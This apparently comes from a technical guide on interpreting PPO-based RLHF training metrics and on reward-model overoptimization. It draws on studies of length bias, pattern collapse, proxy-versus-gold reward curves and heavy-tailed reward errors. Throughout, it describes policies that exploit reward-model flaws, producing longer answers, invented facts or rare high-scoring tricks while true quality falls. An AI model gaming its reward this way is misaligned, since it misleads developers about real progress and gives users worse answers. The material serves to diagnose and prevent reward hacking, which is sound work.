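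The value loss measures the error in the value model's forecasts, but its size depends on the scale of the rewards. Suppose the logged loss is half the mean squared error and equals 0.5, so the mean squared error is 1.0. If the returns (the total rewards the value model predicts) have a variance of 4.0, the forecasts account for 75% of it, but if the variance is 1.0, they are no better than always guessing the average. The loss can also fall because the policy has begun to produce responses with nearly identical rewards, which are easy to forecast and give PPO little to learn from.

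### Entropy, perplexity and finished answers

Entropy measures how spread out the policy's probabilities are. A policy that gives one token nearly all the probability has an entropy close to zero. Some decline in entropy is normal in RLHF, because the policy that maximises the penalised reward puts more probability on high-scoring responses.

TRL's two entropy figures can differ. `policy/entropy_avg` uses the full next-token distribution during the update. `objective/entropy` uses only the tokens sampled before the update and sums their negative log-probabilities over the whole response, so longer responses raise it. For example, if `objective/entropy` is 60 nats at two points in a run but the average response grows from 50 to 100 tokens between them, the figure per token has fallen from 1.2 nats to 0.6.

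The exponential of the per-token entropy is the perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the policy is choosing between. Here the perplexity fell from 3.3 to 1.8 while the logged entropy stayed flat. TRL's list of metrics doesn't include response length, so a developer has to add it to see this fall.

The end-of-text count also needs to be converted to the share of unfinished responses. In a batch of 512 responses, a rise in the count from 410 to 500 means that the unfinished share fell from 20% to 2%. This drop alone raises the average score if the logged score includes the deduction for unfinished responses. The count is misleading if the code pads short responses with the end-of-text token and counts the padding.

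### A rising reward with no better answers

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues at Fudan University and ByteDance tested whether the usual training curves track answer quality. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Chinese model on a million instruction examples, then ran PPO on prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness. Human judges and GPT-4 compared the policy's responses with those of the supervised model.

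In the basic PPO run, the losses converged smoothly and the reward rose, but neither human evaluators nor GPT-4 judged the answers to be better. The policy had settled into fixed patterns that the reward model scored highly, which Zheng and colleagues call pattern collapse. Three other measures changed markedly when the reward scores stopped matching human judgements: perplexity fell, responses grew longer, and the KL divergence from the supervised model rose.

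The reward models had faults that a policy could exploit. In the pairs where the Chinese reward model disagreed most with people, it favoured the longer answer, which often contained invented facts. The English reward model gave lower scores to answers that admitted not knowing something. When a user asked for a recipe for kleicha, an Iraqi biscuit, the reward model preferred a reply that described kleicha as a kind of porridge to one that asked for more information.

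Zheng and colleagues found the three warning signs by comparing runs they already knew to be good or bad. They didn't set thresholds and test them on new runs. Length and perplexity also shifted early in every configuration they tried, including the stable ones. A sudden change in these measures is therefore a reason to read the model's answers, but it doesn't prove that the run has collapsed.

The experiment also doesn't directly test TRL's advice. Zheng and colleagues added the KL penalty later, along with other constraints, so the collapsing run apparently had none, and the reward that kept rising was the raw score. A curve that included the penalty might have turned down as the divergence grew, but whether it did so in time would have depended on β.

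They went on to compare ways of keeping the policy stable.

| Constraint | Result |
|---|---|
| Dividing rewards by a running standard deviation | much the same curves as without it |
| Normalising and clipping rewards | stable for a while, but drift and reward kept climbing |
| Normalising and clipping advantages | similar to clipping rewards, but harder to tune |
| KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.05 | stable over longer training |
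| Entropy bonus, a reward for keeping probabilities spread out | no clear benefit over the KL penalty; a 10% change in one threshold made training fail |
| Different clip ranges for the probability ratio | little effect, and less stable than a KL penalty |
| KL penalty, with ratios measured against the reference model | steadier still, but a weaker final policy |

Looser reward clipping and a smaller KL penalty both led to higher scores late in training, so someone who tuned these settings by final reward would tend to choose the loosest constraints. Zheng and colleagues warn that the higher scores from looser clipping did not mean better results with human judges. With a suitable KL penalty, the responses improved considerably while the divergence stayed close to zero, so a policy can improve even when its KL curve is flat.

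PPO-max is the recipe built from these tests. It normalises and clips rewards using their past mean and variance, then subtracts a KL penalty at each token. The value model starts with the reward model's weights and trains alone before PPO begins. The recipe also clips the gradients and the value loss, keeps only a small store of recent responses, and mixes in pretraining text. Training remained stable for 10,000 steps.

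Human judges compared the final policies with the supervised models on new prompts. For the English model, they preferred the PPO-max answer on 62% of the harmlessness prompts and the supervised model's on 5%, with the rest presumably ties. Helpfulness was much closer, at 44% to 30%. GPT-4's judgments were broadly similar. These comparisons show that PPO-max produced better answers, but they don't validate the reward curve. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge as limitations that the reward score "cannot reliably serve as an indicator" of how well RLHF is going, and that stable training doesn't guarantee better results.

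### What later work confirmed and revised

Kutalev and Markoff (2024), in *Investigating on RLHF methodology*, found that training often diverged suddenly with the running reward normalisation that PPO-max uses. Whitening the advantages within each batch worked much better, but it keeps the gradient at about the same size even after the reward score stops rising. By then the gradient is mostly noise, and the policy gradually deteriorates. Continuing to train after the reward curve plateaus is therefore risky.

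They dealt with this by tracking general benchmarks during training, including GSM8K for arithmetic and MMLU for knowledge, and stopping when a score began to fall. This protects existing abilities but doesn't show whether people prefer the new answers, which needs a separate comparison.

The trained policy's average score rose steadily throughout training, with or without the KL penalty subtracted. Yet in side-by-side comparisons with the supervised model, the trained policy was better on some types of task and worse on others. A likely explanation is that the reward model favored longer summaries. On pairs of summaries written by the supervised model, it matched people's preference 72% of the time when they preferred the longer summary, but only 34% of the time when they preferred the shorter one. Plotting the score separately for each task wouldn't necessarily have revealed the problem,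 because the curve for summaries would have come from the same reward model that misjudged them.

Later work has given more support to other parts of the 2023 recipe. Ahmadian and colleagues also found that clipping the ratio mattered little in RLHF, and Yuan and colleagues' work on long reasoning supports training the value model first. The finding that a KL penalty is critical now looks specific to learned rewards, since many developers train reasoning models without the penalty.

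### How much of the gain is length

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measures how much of the rise in reward came from longer answers. It compares scores only between responses of similar length.

Suppose short answers score 1.0 on average and long ones 2.0. The supervised model writes 80% short answers, for a mean of 1.2, and after PPO the policy writes 80% long ones, for a mean of 1.8. The mean has risen by 0.6, although neither short nor long answers score higher on average than before. If PPO also raised the scores in both groups by 0.1, the total gain would be 0.7, and only 14% of it would be independent of length.

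Singhal and colleagues applied this to Llama-7B policies on three tasks, using bands of 20 tokens. WebGPT has general questions with human preferences, Stack has technical questions with answers ranked by upvotes, and RLCD has conversations with machine-generated preferences.

| Task | Mean length before and after PPO, in tokens | Rise in score | Rise within length bands | Share not due to length |
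|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2.0% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53.4% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27.2% |

The WebGPT figure is striking but uncertain, because the old and new answers differed so much in length that few length bands contained both. Tripling the KL penalty brought the average answer down to 120 tokens, which made the comparison fairer. The share of the gain not due to length then rose to 15.1%. Stack's supervised model already wrote close to the length limit, so its policy could not raise the score as much by writing more.

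Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. Language models acting as simulated annotators compared each policy's outputs with the supervised model's. The length-only policies won 56%, 59% and 64% of comparisons on the three tasks, about the same as the 58%, 58% and 63% won by policies trained with the learned reward.

A simple preference for long answers doesn't fit the simulated annotators' choices on WebGPT. The length-only policy averaged 118 tokens, about half as many as the ordinary PPO policy, and won nearly as often. Picking the longest of eight answers from the supervised model gave an average of 141 tokens but a win rate of only 48%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty ruled out repetition and padding, so the policy had to reach the target length by writing more descriptively. The check by length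 shows where the score came from, but people still have to judge whether the extra text is useful, because longer answers can be better.

The comparison works best when both models answer the same prompts, because prompts that call for long answers may also tend to produce higher or lower scores. Features other than length can matter too. When Singhal and colleagues trained a policy only for harmlessness, the reward model slightly favoured shorter answers and the responses didn't get longer, but the text eventually began to look strange. A developer can sort responses by any feature the reward model might favour, such as headings or confident wording.

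In the three main runs, KL divergence usually fell during the second half of training. This can raise the penalised reward even when the reward model's score stays the same. In a hypothetical example with β at 0.05 and a steady score of 3.0, a fall in KL from 40 nats to 20 raises the penalised reward from 1.0 to 2.0. The policy now earns the same score while staying closer to the reference model, which is an improvement under PPO's objective but not in the reward model's estimate of preference.

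### Scores on new prompts

Even an accurate reward can rise on the training prompts without a matching improvement on other prompts. In *DAPO*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. In most of their experiments, the training reward rose steadily regardless of the settings. But the final training reward often had "little correlation" with accuracy on the validation problems. They attribute this to overfitting.

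DAPO builds on GRPO and uses neither a learned reward model nor a KL penalty, so the result concerns a different gap from the one Zheng and colleagues found. The reward accurately measured success on the training problems, but that success didn't carry over reliably to new ones.

Scoring the policy regularly on a fixed set of held-out prompts helps distinguish overfitting from behavior that the reward model overvalues. If the score rises on the training prompts but stays flat on the held-out ones, the policy has overfitted. If it rises on both, the policy has learned something that transfers to new prompts, but this could still be a habit that the reward model scores too highly.

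Yu and colleagues track reward, response length, entropy and the probability of the generated tokens. They read length together with validation accuracy, because length can stall or fall for long periods even when training is going well. When entropy dropped quickly, many answers to the same prompt were nearly identical and the policy stopped exploring. Very high entropy often went with gibberish and repetition. A slow rise in entropy went with better performance in their runs. Aiming for that rise suits reasoning models, which have to discover new solutions, but a summariser can lose some variety without harm.

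Their system also drops prompts for which all 16 sampled answers are right or all are wrong, since they produce no advantage. A developer who does the same should log the reward before filtering. Suppose the policy solves half the prompts every time and gets 60% of answers right on the rest. Its true accuracy is 80%, but a log made after filtering would show 60%, and could stay there even as the policy learned to solve more prompts every time.

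### Looking behind the average score

The mean reward can rise because every response scores a little higher or because a few score much higher. For example, if 100 responses all score 2.0 and ten of them rise to 7.0, the mean rises to 2.5. The median stays at 2.0, and users who receive the other 90 responses would notice no difference. If those ten responses share a trick that the reward model overvalues, further training will probably make it more common.

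Zheng and colleagues saw this kind of change on a held-out set of prompts. The distribution of scores kept the same shape while training was stable, then developed a long tail after the collapse. They argue that the best policy should come from before the collapse.

Plotting the median and the 10th, 90th and 99th percentiles beside the mean makes such a tail visible. An older Hugging Face logging guide listed the standard deviation and a histogram of the rewards, but the current list of PPO metrics includes only the mean reward, so users have to add these plots themselves.

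The average score also moves when the mix of prompts changes, because the zero point of the scores can differ from prompt to prompt. Kutalev and Markoff removed this effect by plotting the supervised model's average score on the same prompts alongside the policy's. For scores that depend mostly on the prompt, Hugging Face's *Training FAQ* suggests subtracting the score of the prompt alone. This takes less compute but is less reliable, because a reward model trained on complete answers hasn't learned to score prompts without them.

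### Reading the responses

Some faults that barely affect the metrics are obvious in the generated text. Hugging Face's examples are a bug in the prompt or post-processing, and settings that cut responses off too soon. To help users catch such faults, TRL periodically prints sample responses with their scores. In an early example of this practice, Weights & Biases' report *Transformer Reinforcement Learning* used a table of generated text to check the progress of a run that had a film-review sentiment classifier as its reward.

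Reading a model's summaries can reveal faults, as TRL's own sample output shows. In one Reddit post, a 22-year-old who has been with his girlfriend for five years has fallen for a friend and has had to admit it to his girlfriend. The model summarizes the post as being about someone who is in love with a friend, doesn't know how to get rid of the feelings and is desperate. This summary is fluent and accurate but leaves out the girlfriend. It scores 3.92. A second summary, about someone's revenge on their mother for waking them with a loud television, covers its post well and scores 6.84. The scores are for different prompts, so the gap between them doesn't show that the omission lowered the first score. A developer could test this by adding the girlfriend to the first summary and scoring it again.

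Editing a response and rescoring it can also test for other suspected faults. If the score rises when someone adds a sentence with no content, or falls when they replace an invented fact with "I don't know", the reward model has a weakness that PPO can exploit.

The model's responses to a few fixed prompts, sampled at regular intervals, show how its style changes over the run. The highest-scoring responses in the latest batch are the most likely place to find reward exploitation, and a random sample shows how common it is. Hiding the scores while reading helps, because a high score makes a weak answer easier to overlook.

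### Common patterns and what to check next

Several causes can produce the same curve, so the last column suggests a check that helps to tell them apart.

| Pattern in the log | Likely causes | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Score rises, penalised reward falls | drift costs more than the score gains; a controller is raising β; learning rate too high | plot β and the penalty, then compare answers from before and after the fall |
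| Score and length rise together | the reward model favours length; the answers contain more useful detail | compare scores within length bands, then ask people about pairs of similar length |
| Score and KL climb quickly, perplexity drops | pattern collapse | read the highest-scoring responses and compare with an earlier checkpoint |
| Mean score rises, median stays flat | a few responses exploit the reward model; real gains on one type of prompt | read the top 1% and sort them by type of prompt |
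| Score is flat, KL keeps rising | noisy updates after learning has stopped | run general benchmarks on the policy from the start of the plateau and on the current one |
| Score is flat, KL falls, penalised reward rises | the policy is earning the same score with less drift | confirm that the score holds on held-out prompts |
| Training score rises, held-out score doesn't | overfitting to the training prompts | count how often each prompt has been repeated |
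| Mean ratio is near 1, clip fraction is high | large changes that cancel out in the mean | list the tokens with the most extreme ratios |
| Ratios differ from 1 before the first gradient step | dropout; different sampling and training software; stale weights | compare both programs' log-probabilities on a fresh batch |
| Value loss falls, score doesn't rise | rewards have become nearly identical; the value model is still catching up | compare the error with the variance of the returns |
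| End-of-text count falls | responses are reaching the length limit; the batch size has changed | divide by the number of responses and read the endings |
| Every curve looks healthy, but people see no improvement | errors in the reward model | collect human comparisons of the current policy's answers and measure the reward model's accuracy on them |

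## Finding where a rising reward stops meaning better answers

Stiennon and colleagues tested how far PPO can optimise a policy before the reward model's scores stop being useful. They trained several summarisers against one early reward model, lowering the KL coefficient β to optimise harder. Human labellers then compared each policy's summaries with the human-written ones.

Light optimisation against the reward model improved the summaries. As the optimisation became stronger, labellers first liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted, then less than they had liked earlier ones. Eventually the scores were negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences, so a higher score was evidence of a worse summariser.

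Halving β from 0.10 to 0.05 multiplied the drift by five. Three policies trained against this reward model ended 3.8 nats from the reference at a β of 0.10, 9.4 nats at 0.07 and 19.0 nats at 0.05. The most heavily optimised policy whose summaries the researchers published was about 250 nats from the reference. Their final policies, trained against a later reward model, ended at 14 and 18 nats.

Training on one score can also make other measures less reliable. ROUGE, an older metric, counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary. It agreed with labellers on about 57% of pairs written by supervised models, but on only about 50% of pairs written by PPO-trained policies, which is no better than guessing. Those policies had never trained on ROUGE, so the drop came from the change in their summaries. The reward models still agreed with labellers on 62% of the PPO pairs.

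Bai and colleagues checked their reward scores without collecting new human judgements. They split their comparison data in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. PPO optimised the policy against the "train" model, while the "test" model scored the same policy without influencing it. If the train score rises and the test score doesn't, the policy has learned to exploit errors specific to the train model. *RLHF Deciphered*, a 2024 review, reports that they found less robustness with smaller reward models and at higher rewards.

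Agreement between the two models is weaker evidence than disagreement, because both halves of the data came from the same labelling effort. If the labellers tended to reward confident wording, both models would probably learn to do so, and both scores would rise as the policy became more confident. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that such correlated failures make the test inconclusive.

The reward score also rose roughly in a straight line with the square root of the KL divergence. Small policy changes should produce this pattern, since the score grows in proportion to the change and KL grows with its square. If a policy gains 1.0 in score over its first 4 nats, the same line predicts a total gain of 2.0 at 16 nats.

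### A model in place of the labellers

Tracing the whole curve with human judges is expensive because measuring small differences in preference takes many comparisons. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the judges with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores, the gold reward, as the truth. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher gold score as the preferred one.

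The researchers used 90,000 of these comparisons to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using PPO in one set of experiments and best-of-N sampling in another. The PPO runs had no KL penalty, except in a separate test. Because the gold model could score any number of responses, the researchers could compare the two rewards throughout a run. The gold reward rose, peaked and fell while the proxy reward kept rising.

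One riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", shows how the proxy and gold scores can diverge. Out of ten sampled answers, "A sponge" had the highest proxy score (proxy 0.23, gold 0.48). Out of 100, the highest-scoring answer by proxy was about a tornado (proxy 0.90, gold −0.34). But out of 30,000, it was about a pothole and had a gold score of 0.55. The smooth rise and fall in gold score therefore appears only in averages over many questions.

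The experiment measures a proxy's errors relative to the gold model, so it misses any errors the gold model makes in predicting human preferences. The proxies and the gold model were all GPT-3 models, so they may share some errors. Real reward models could therefore diverge from human preferences sooner than these proxies diverged from the gold reward.

### The fitted curve and its peak

For PPO, Gao and colleagues fitted the gold reward with

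$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha_{\mathrm{RL}}-\beta_{\mathrm{RL}}\ln d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

where R is the gain in gold reward over the starting policy. The coefficient α_RL describes the early gain, and β_RL describes how quickly further drift erodes it. Gao and colleagues estimate β_RL from a run's results, and it is unrelated to the penalty coefficient β.

The gold reward peaks where the slope of this curve is zero:

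$$R'(d)=\alpha_{\mathrm{RL}}-\beta_{\mathrm{RL}}\ln d-\beta_{\mathrm{RL}}=0\quad\Rightarrow\quad d^{*}=e^{\,\alpha_{\mathrm{RL}}/\beta_{\mathrm{RL}}-1}$$

The gain at the peak is β_RL × d*. The curve returns to zero at d = exp(α_RL/β_RL), where the KL divergence is about 7.4 (e²) times its value at the peak.

In an invented example, α_RL is 1 and β_RL is 0.4. The gain peaks at d = e^1.5, or about 4.5, which is a KL divergence of about 20 nats. It falls back to zero at about 148 nats. The last column assumes a proxy reward that rises by 1.2 for each unit of d.

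| KL from the reference, in nats | d | Gain in gold reward | Gain in proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 1.52 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 1.71 | 3.8 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 1.79 | 5.4 |
| 40 | 6.3 | 1.66 | 7.6 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 0.79 | 12.0 |
| 148 | 12.2 | 0.00 | 14.6 |

The proxy column doesn't show where the gold reward began to fall. A developer who saw only the proxy score would think the policy had improved nearly three times as much at 148 nats as at 20, although at 148 nats it was no better than the starting model.

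The curve is fairly flat near its top, so a developer doesn't have to find the exact peak, only avoid passing it by a wide margin. Whatever the two coefficients are, the formula gives 95% of the maximum gain at half the peak's KL divergence, 92% at twice the peak's and 61% at four times. Without a penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so a run with twice as many steps as it took to reach the peak would fall to about 61%.

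The formula is an empirical fit. Its slope is infinite at zero drift, so it can't be right at the start of a run. Gao and colleagues tried forms without this problem, but they fitted or extrapolated less well. They tested their best-of-N formula, R(d) = d(α − βd) with its own fitted coefficients, more strictly. They chose it using data up to N = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then predicted the results up to N = 60,000 (about 10 nats). For PPO, they checked that a fit to the low-KL part of a curve extended to the rest, but they had chosen the formula after seeing the PPO data.

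### What moves the peak

Larger proxy reward models allowed more optimisation before the gold reward fell. α_RL was almost the same for every size, while β_RL fell smoothly as the proxies grew. The peak's location depends exponentially on α_RL/β_RL, so a modest fall in β_RL can move it a long way. In the invented case, lowering β_RL from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from 20 to 106 nats.

More comparison data also raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimization, but the pattern was less regular than for model size. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than random guessing, which has a loss of 0.693. Proxies trained for one pass over 2,000 comparisons had an average loss of 0.686. Four passes over the same comparisons lowered the loss only to 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655.

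The gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, although a more capable policy might be expected to find a reward model's errors sooner. The gap between proxy and gold reward was also nearly the same. The larger policy gained less from training, apparently because it started from a higher level. These results cover only two sizes, so they are weak evidence about much larger models.

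In the separate test of the KL penalty, the gold reward depended on how far the policy had drifted, not on the size of the penalty. The penalty acted like early stopping: it made the policy settle at a lower KL divergence but didn't improve the answers at a given divergence. It did raise the proxy reward, which widened the gap between proxy and gold. A developer comparing a penalised and an unpenalised run by proxy reward would therefore wrongly pick the penalised one. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

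Best-of-N gains much more reward than PPO for each nat of KL divergence. Choosing the best of N samples gives a KL divergence from the original policy of at most ln N − (N − 1)/N, or about 3.2 nats for 64 samples. Stiennon and colleagues found that labellers judged PPO and best-of-N summaries to be of similar quality when their average rewards were equal, even though the PPO policy had drifted further. Gao and colleagues found broadly the same pattern with gold rewards, although PPO eventually reached a higher peak. A KL limit that suits best-of-N could therefore stop PPO far too early.

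### How much optimisation the data can support

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, September 2026) argues that, with M comparisons and a drift budget of K nats, the achievable gain grows as the square root of the smaller of ln M and K.

Their model treats training as a search among many possible responses. Each response has a true reward drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes a random share p of the responses relevant, and the starting policy picks among them without regard to reward. Any policy trained on the comparisons then has an average gain of at most

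$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

K limits the gain because responses with very high rewards are rare, and a policy must move far from its starting distribution to produce them reliably. Aouad and colleagues prove this limit by showing that the gain can't exceed K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive number t. This expression is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). With σ = 1, a budget of 2 nats allows an average gain of at most 2, and doubling that gain requires at least 8 nats.

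The limit from M exists because M comparisons include at most 2M responses and contain no information about any others. On average, 2pM of these responses are relevant to a given prompt. Even someone who knew their true rewards could do no better than pick the best one. The best of N draws from a normal distribution is about σ√(2 ln N) above the average, which grows very slowly with N.

Suppose p is 0.5, so that 2pM equals M. With 1,000 comparisons, the ceiling is about 3.7σ, and drift beyond 6.9 nats can't raise it. With a million comparisons, the ceiling is about 5.3σ, reached at 13.8 nats. A thousand times as much data raises the ceiling by only 41%. Aouad and colleagues also construct policies that come within a constant factor of these limits, even with noisy labels. They recommend increasing the drift budget in line with ln(pM). The formula predicts that gains will level off, but it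 doesn't by itself predict a fall.

A 70-billion-parameter gold reward model labelled between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Aouad and colleagues trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on these labels and recorded the highest gold reward that each proxy achieved. They fitted several formulas to the results. The table shows R², the share of variation each formula explained, for best-of-N.

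| Gain grows with | 0.6B proxy, clean labels | 0.6B proxy, noisy labels | 1.7B proxy, noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| √(ln M) | 0.992 | 0.951 | 0.963 |
| ln M | 0.990 | 0.954 | 0.957 |
| √M | 0.803 | 0.775 | 0.743 |
| M | 0.571 | 0.537 | 0.511 |

The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but they barely separate √(ln M) from ln M. This is because, over this range of M, the two curves differ by only a few per cent of the total rise when one is linearly rescaled to match the other. Statistical tests favoured √(ln M) for both larger proxies with clean labels, but ln M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better with noisy labels.

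The larger datasets also covered more prompts, and some of the measured gain may come from that variety. Each prompt supplied 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. The experiments used best-of-N and a reweighting of sampled responses that approximates the ideal KL-penalised policy, with no PPO training or human labels. The results are good evidence that extra data brings diminishing returns, but they don't establish a KL limit for a PPO run.

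### Why the curve turns

The simplest account of an imperfect reward model treats its score as the true reward plus random noise. Selecting high scores then selects partly for quality and partly for lucky noise. If both are normally distributed and independent, the expected gain in true reward is a fixed share of the gain in score:

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true reward})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true reward})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

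With variances of 1 and 0.5, the share is two-thirds, so a rise of 3 in the score brings an expected rise of 2 in true reward. The policy keeps improving, though by less than the score rises. As Gao and colleagues point out, noise of this kind can't explain a fall in true reward.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extrapolation. Suppose each worked example improves an answer up to the third and each one after that makes it worse, but the training comparisons contain only answers with three or fewer. A reward model could fit those comparisons perfectly and still score an answer with ten examples above one with three. PPO would then keep adding examples after they stopped helping. Gao and colleagues offer this as an interpretation of β_RL and don't test it separately. It fits their finding that larger reward models, which should extrapolate better, had a lower β_RL.

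True quality can also start to fall as reward rises even if the reward model is right on average at every level of quality. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives an example in which true quality follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The reward model scores answers exactly if their quality is more than one standard deviation from the average. It adds an error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2 to the scores of all other answers. The averages below come from working through this example.

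| Answers kept | Average true quality |
|---|---|
| all | 0 |
| score above 0 | 0.56 |
| score above 1 | 0.74 |
| score above 2 | 0.57 |
| score above 3 | 0.34 |

Excellent answers are rare and middling ones are common. As the cut-off rises, middling answers with large positive errors increasingly outnumber the excellent ones, and average quality falls. This happens because the size of the error depends on the quality of the answer. The reward model would still pass a check that its scores are unbiased for good, average and bad answers.

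### Rare, enormous errors

A KL penalty can fail completely if the reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. Kwa and colleagues distinguish light-tailed errors, where extreme values become rare very quickly, from heavy-tailed ones, where they become rare more slowly. The normal distribution is light-tailed, while financial returns are heavy-tailed.

Suppose one response in a million is no better than average but scores 1,000 because of an error. A policy that produces such responses 0.5% of the time raises its mean score by about 5, at a KL divergence of only 0.038 nats. If one response in a trillion scores a million, producing those responses 0.0005% of the time gives the same gain at about 0.00007 nats. With ever rarer and larger errors, the mean score can therefore rise by any amount while the KL divergence approaches zero and the answers get no better. If scores were instead normally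 distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a divergence of 0.038 nats would allow a gain of less than 0.3.

A small KL divergence therefore doesn't guarantee good answers. Adjusting β to hit a target divergence doesn't solve the problem either, because the policy can stay at the target while making its rare errors more extreme. The theorem shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that PPO will find them. Kwa and colleagues note that the outcome depends on how training proceeds, and that a bounded reward would rule out this failure.

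Reducing the penalty does no harm when errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality. In that case, true reward rises without limit as β approaches zero, provided that there is no limit on how good an answer can be.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, of about 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores on 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model looked roughly normal, but its scores on random tokens were less clearly so. The highest score found in an automated search of token sequences was 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for the chat model. Producing that sequence 1% of the time would raise the mean score by only about 0.02 and add 13 nats of drift, because the chat model would almost never write it. Enormous scores with little drift, which the theorem requires, don't seem to be possible with these reward models, though the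 search covered only a tiny fraction of possible text.

Light-tailed, independent errors wouldn't make the gold reward fall, so they don't explain the fall that Gao and colleagues found. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely reason is that errors in real reward models depend on quality, so that the responses a reward model overrates most tend to be bad. They can't rule out that OpenAI's reward models had heavier tails than the open ones they tested.

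### A peak in general instruction-following

Sun, Gupta and Iyyer (2023), in *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation*, found a rise and fall in a different setting. They used PPO with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's weights and trains small matrices added to them. The matrices had about 0.2% as many parameters as LLaMA-7B, and training needed two processors instead of eight. Language models simulating human annotators compared the policy's answers to 805 instructions with those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

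The supervised model won 37.0% of these comparisons. After 100 PPO steps, the LoRA policy won 47.5%, slightly more than the 46.7% for a published policy in which PPO updated all the weights. A LoRA policy trained without a KL penalty won 48.2%. Sun and colleagues suggest that LoRA itself limits how far the policy can change, but they lacked the hardware to test updating all the weights without the penalty.

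Across all of Sun and colleagues' versions, the win rate rose sharply with KL, peaked at roughly 0.05 to 0.12 nats per token (10 to 24 nats for a 200-token answer), and then dropped. The reward score rose linearly with the square root of KL until KL reached about 0.16 nats per token. Sun and colleagues propose monitoring the ratio of the reward score to the square root of KL for signs of overoptimization. But in their experiments, the relationship stayed linear until after the win rate had begun to drop, so a change in it would have come too late as a warning.

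They also measured factual precision by asking each model for biographies of 183 people and calculating the share of individual claims that were correct.

| Model | Factual precision | Claims per biography |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 39.7% | 19.3 |
| PPO on all weights | 34.5% | 37.1 |
| PPO with LoRA and a KL penalty | 39.4% | 26.7 |
| PPO with LoRA, no penalty | 38.4% | 33.9 |

Every PPO policy was less precise than the supervised model, though the difference was negligible for LoRA with a KL penalty. Fully trained PPO nearly doubled the number of claims. Multiplying the averages gives about 13 correct claims per biography instead of 8, but about 24 false ones instead of 12. A judge who values detail could prefer the longer biography, while a reader who needs accurate facts would be worse off. Where the peak is, and even whether training has passed it, can therefore depend on which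 quality the developer measures.

### Why these laws can't tell a new run when to stop

A developer needs gold rewards from the run itself to estimate α_RL and β_RL in Gao and colleagues' formula. Early measurements give a poor estimate of the peak. In the invented case, the true peak is at 20 nats and the true gain at 5 nats is 1.52. If the developer knows that α_RL is exactly 1 and measures the gain at 5 nats, a measurement 0.1 too low puts the peak at 11 nats, and one 0.1 too high puts it at 45.

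Coefficients from another project don't solve this, because they change with the reward model's size and data and with the optimisation method. Expressing drift per token doesn't give a common limit either. Stiennon and colleagues' final policies had drifted by at least 0.29 nats per token, assuming their summaries stayed within the 48-token limit, and labellers still preferred those summaries to the human-written ones. Sun and colleagues' policies had passed their peak at less than half that drift.

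Aouad and colleagues' rule requires σ, the spread of true rewards, and p, the share of the data relevant to a typical prompt, neither of which appears in a training log. Kwa and colleagues' distinction depends on the errors in the score, which a developer can calculate only by comparing the scores with true preferences. Methods such as DPO drop the reward model but don't avoid the problem. Aouad and colleagues cite work that found the same rise and fall in those methods.

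The proxy reward and the drift in the training log can both keep rising smoothly before and after answer quality peaks. To find the peak, a developer has to save checkpoints at several levels of drift and compare their answers using judgements made without the reward model. Gao and colleagues' curve is flat near its peak, so the checkpoints can be spaced by doubling the KL divergence, for example at 5, 10, 20 and 40 nats. If that curve applies and the peak lies within the range, one of the checkpoints will have at least 95% of the maximum gain.

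## Testing the policy against human preferences

A developer with PPO checkpoints at KL divergences of 5, 10, 20 and 40 nats from the reference model wants to know which one people prefer, and whether any of them beats the SFT model. To find out, the developer has every model answer the same set of prompts, then asks people to choose between the answers without telling them which model wrote each one.

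The test prompts should be new to both the policy and the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues split the InstructGPT data by customer, so the test prompts came only from customers with no prompts in the training set. They also removed prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt, and kept at most 200 per customer. A random split would have been a weaker test, because a customer who submits many near-copies of one request would probably have had some in both the training and test sets.

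Each model answers every prompt once, with the same sampling settings and length limit. Regenerating poor answers for only one model would give that model the advantage of best-of-N sampling.

Labellers then compare pairs of answers without knowing which model wrote each one. The order matters because people may favour the answer they read first. If they choose the first of two equally good answers 60% of the time, a PPO model whose answers always come first will win 60% of comparisons without being any better. Showing each pair in both orders, to different labellers, cancels this effect. Randomising the order cancels it only on average, but needs just one judgement per pair.

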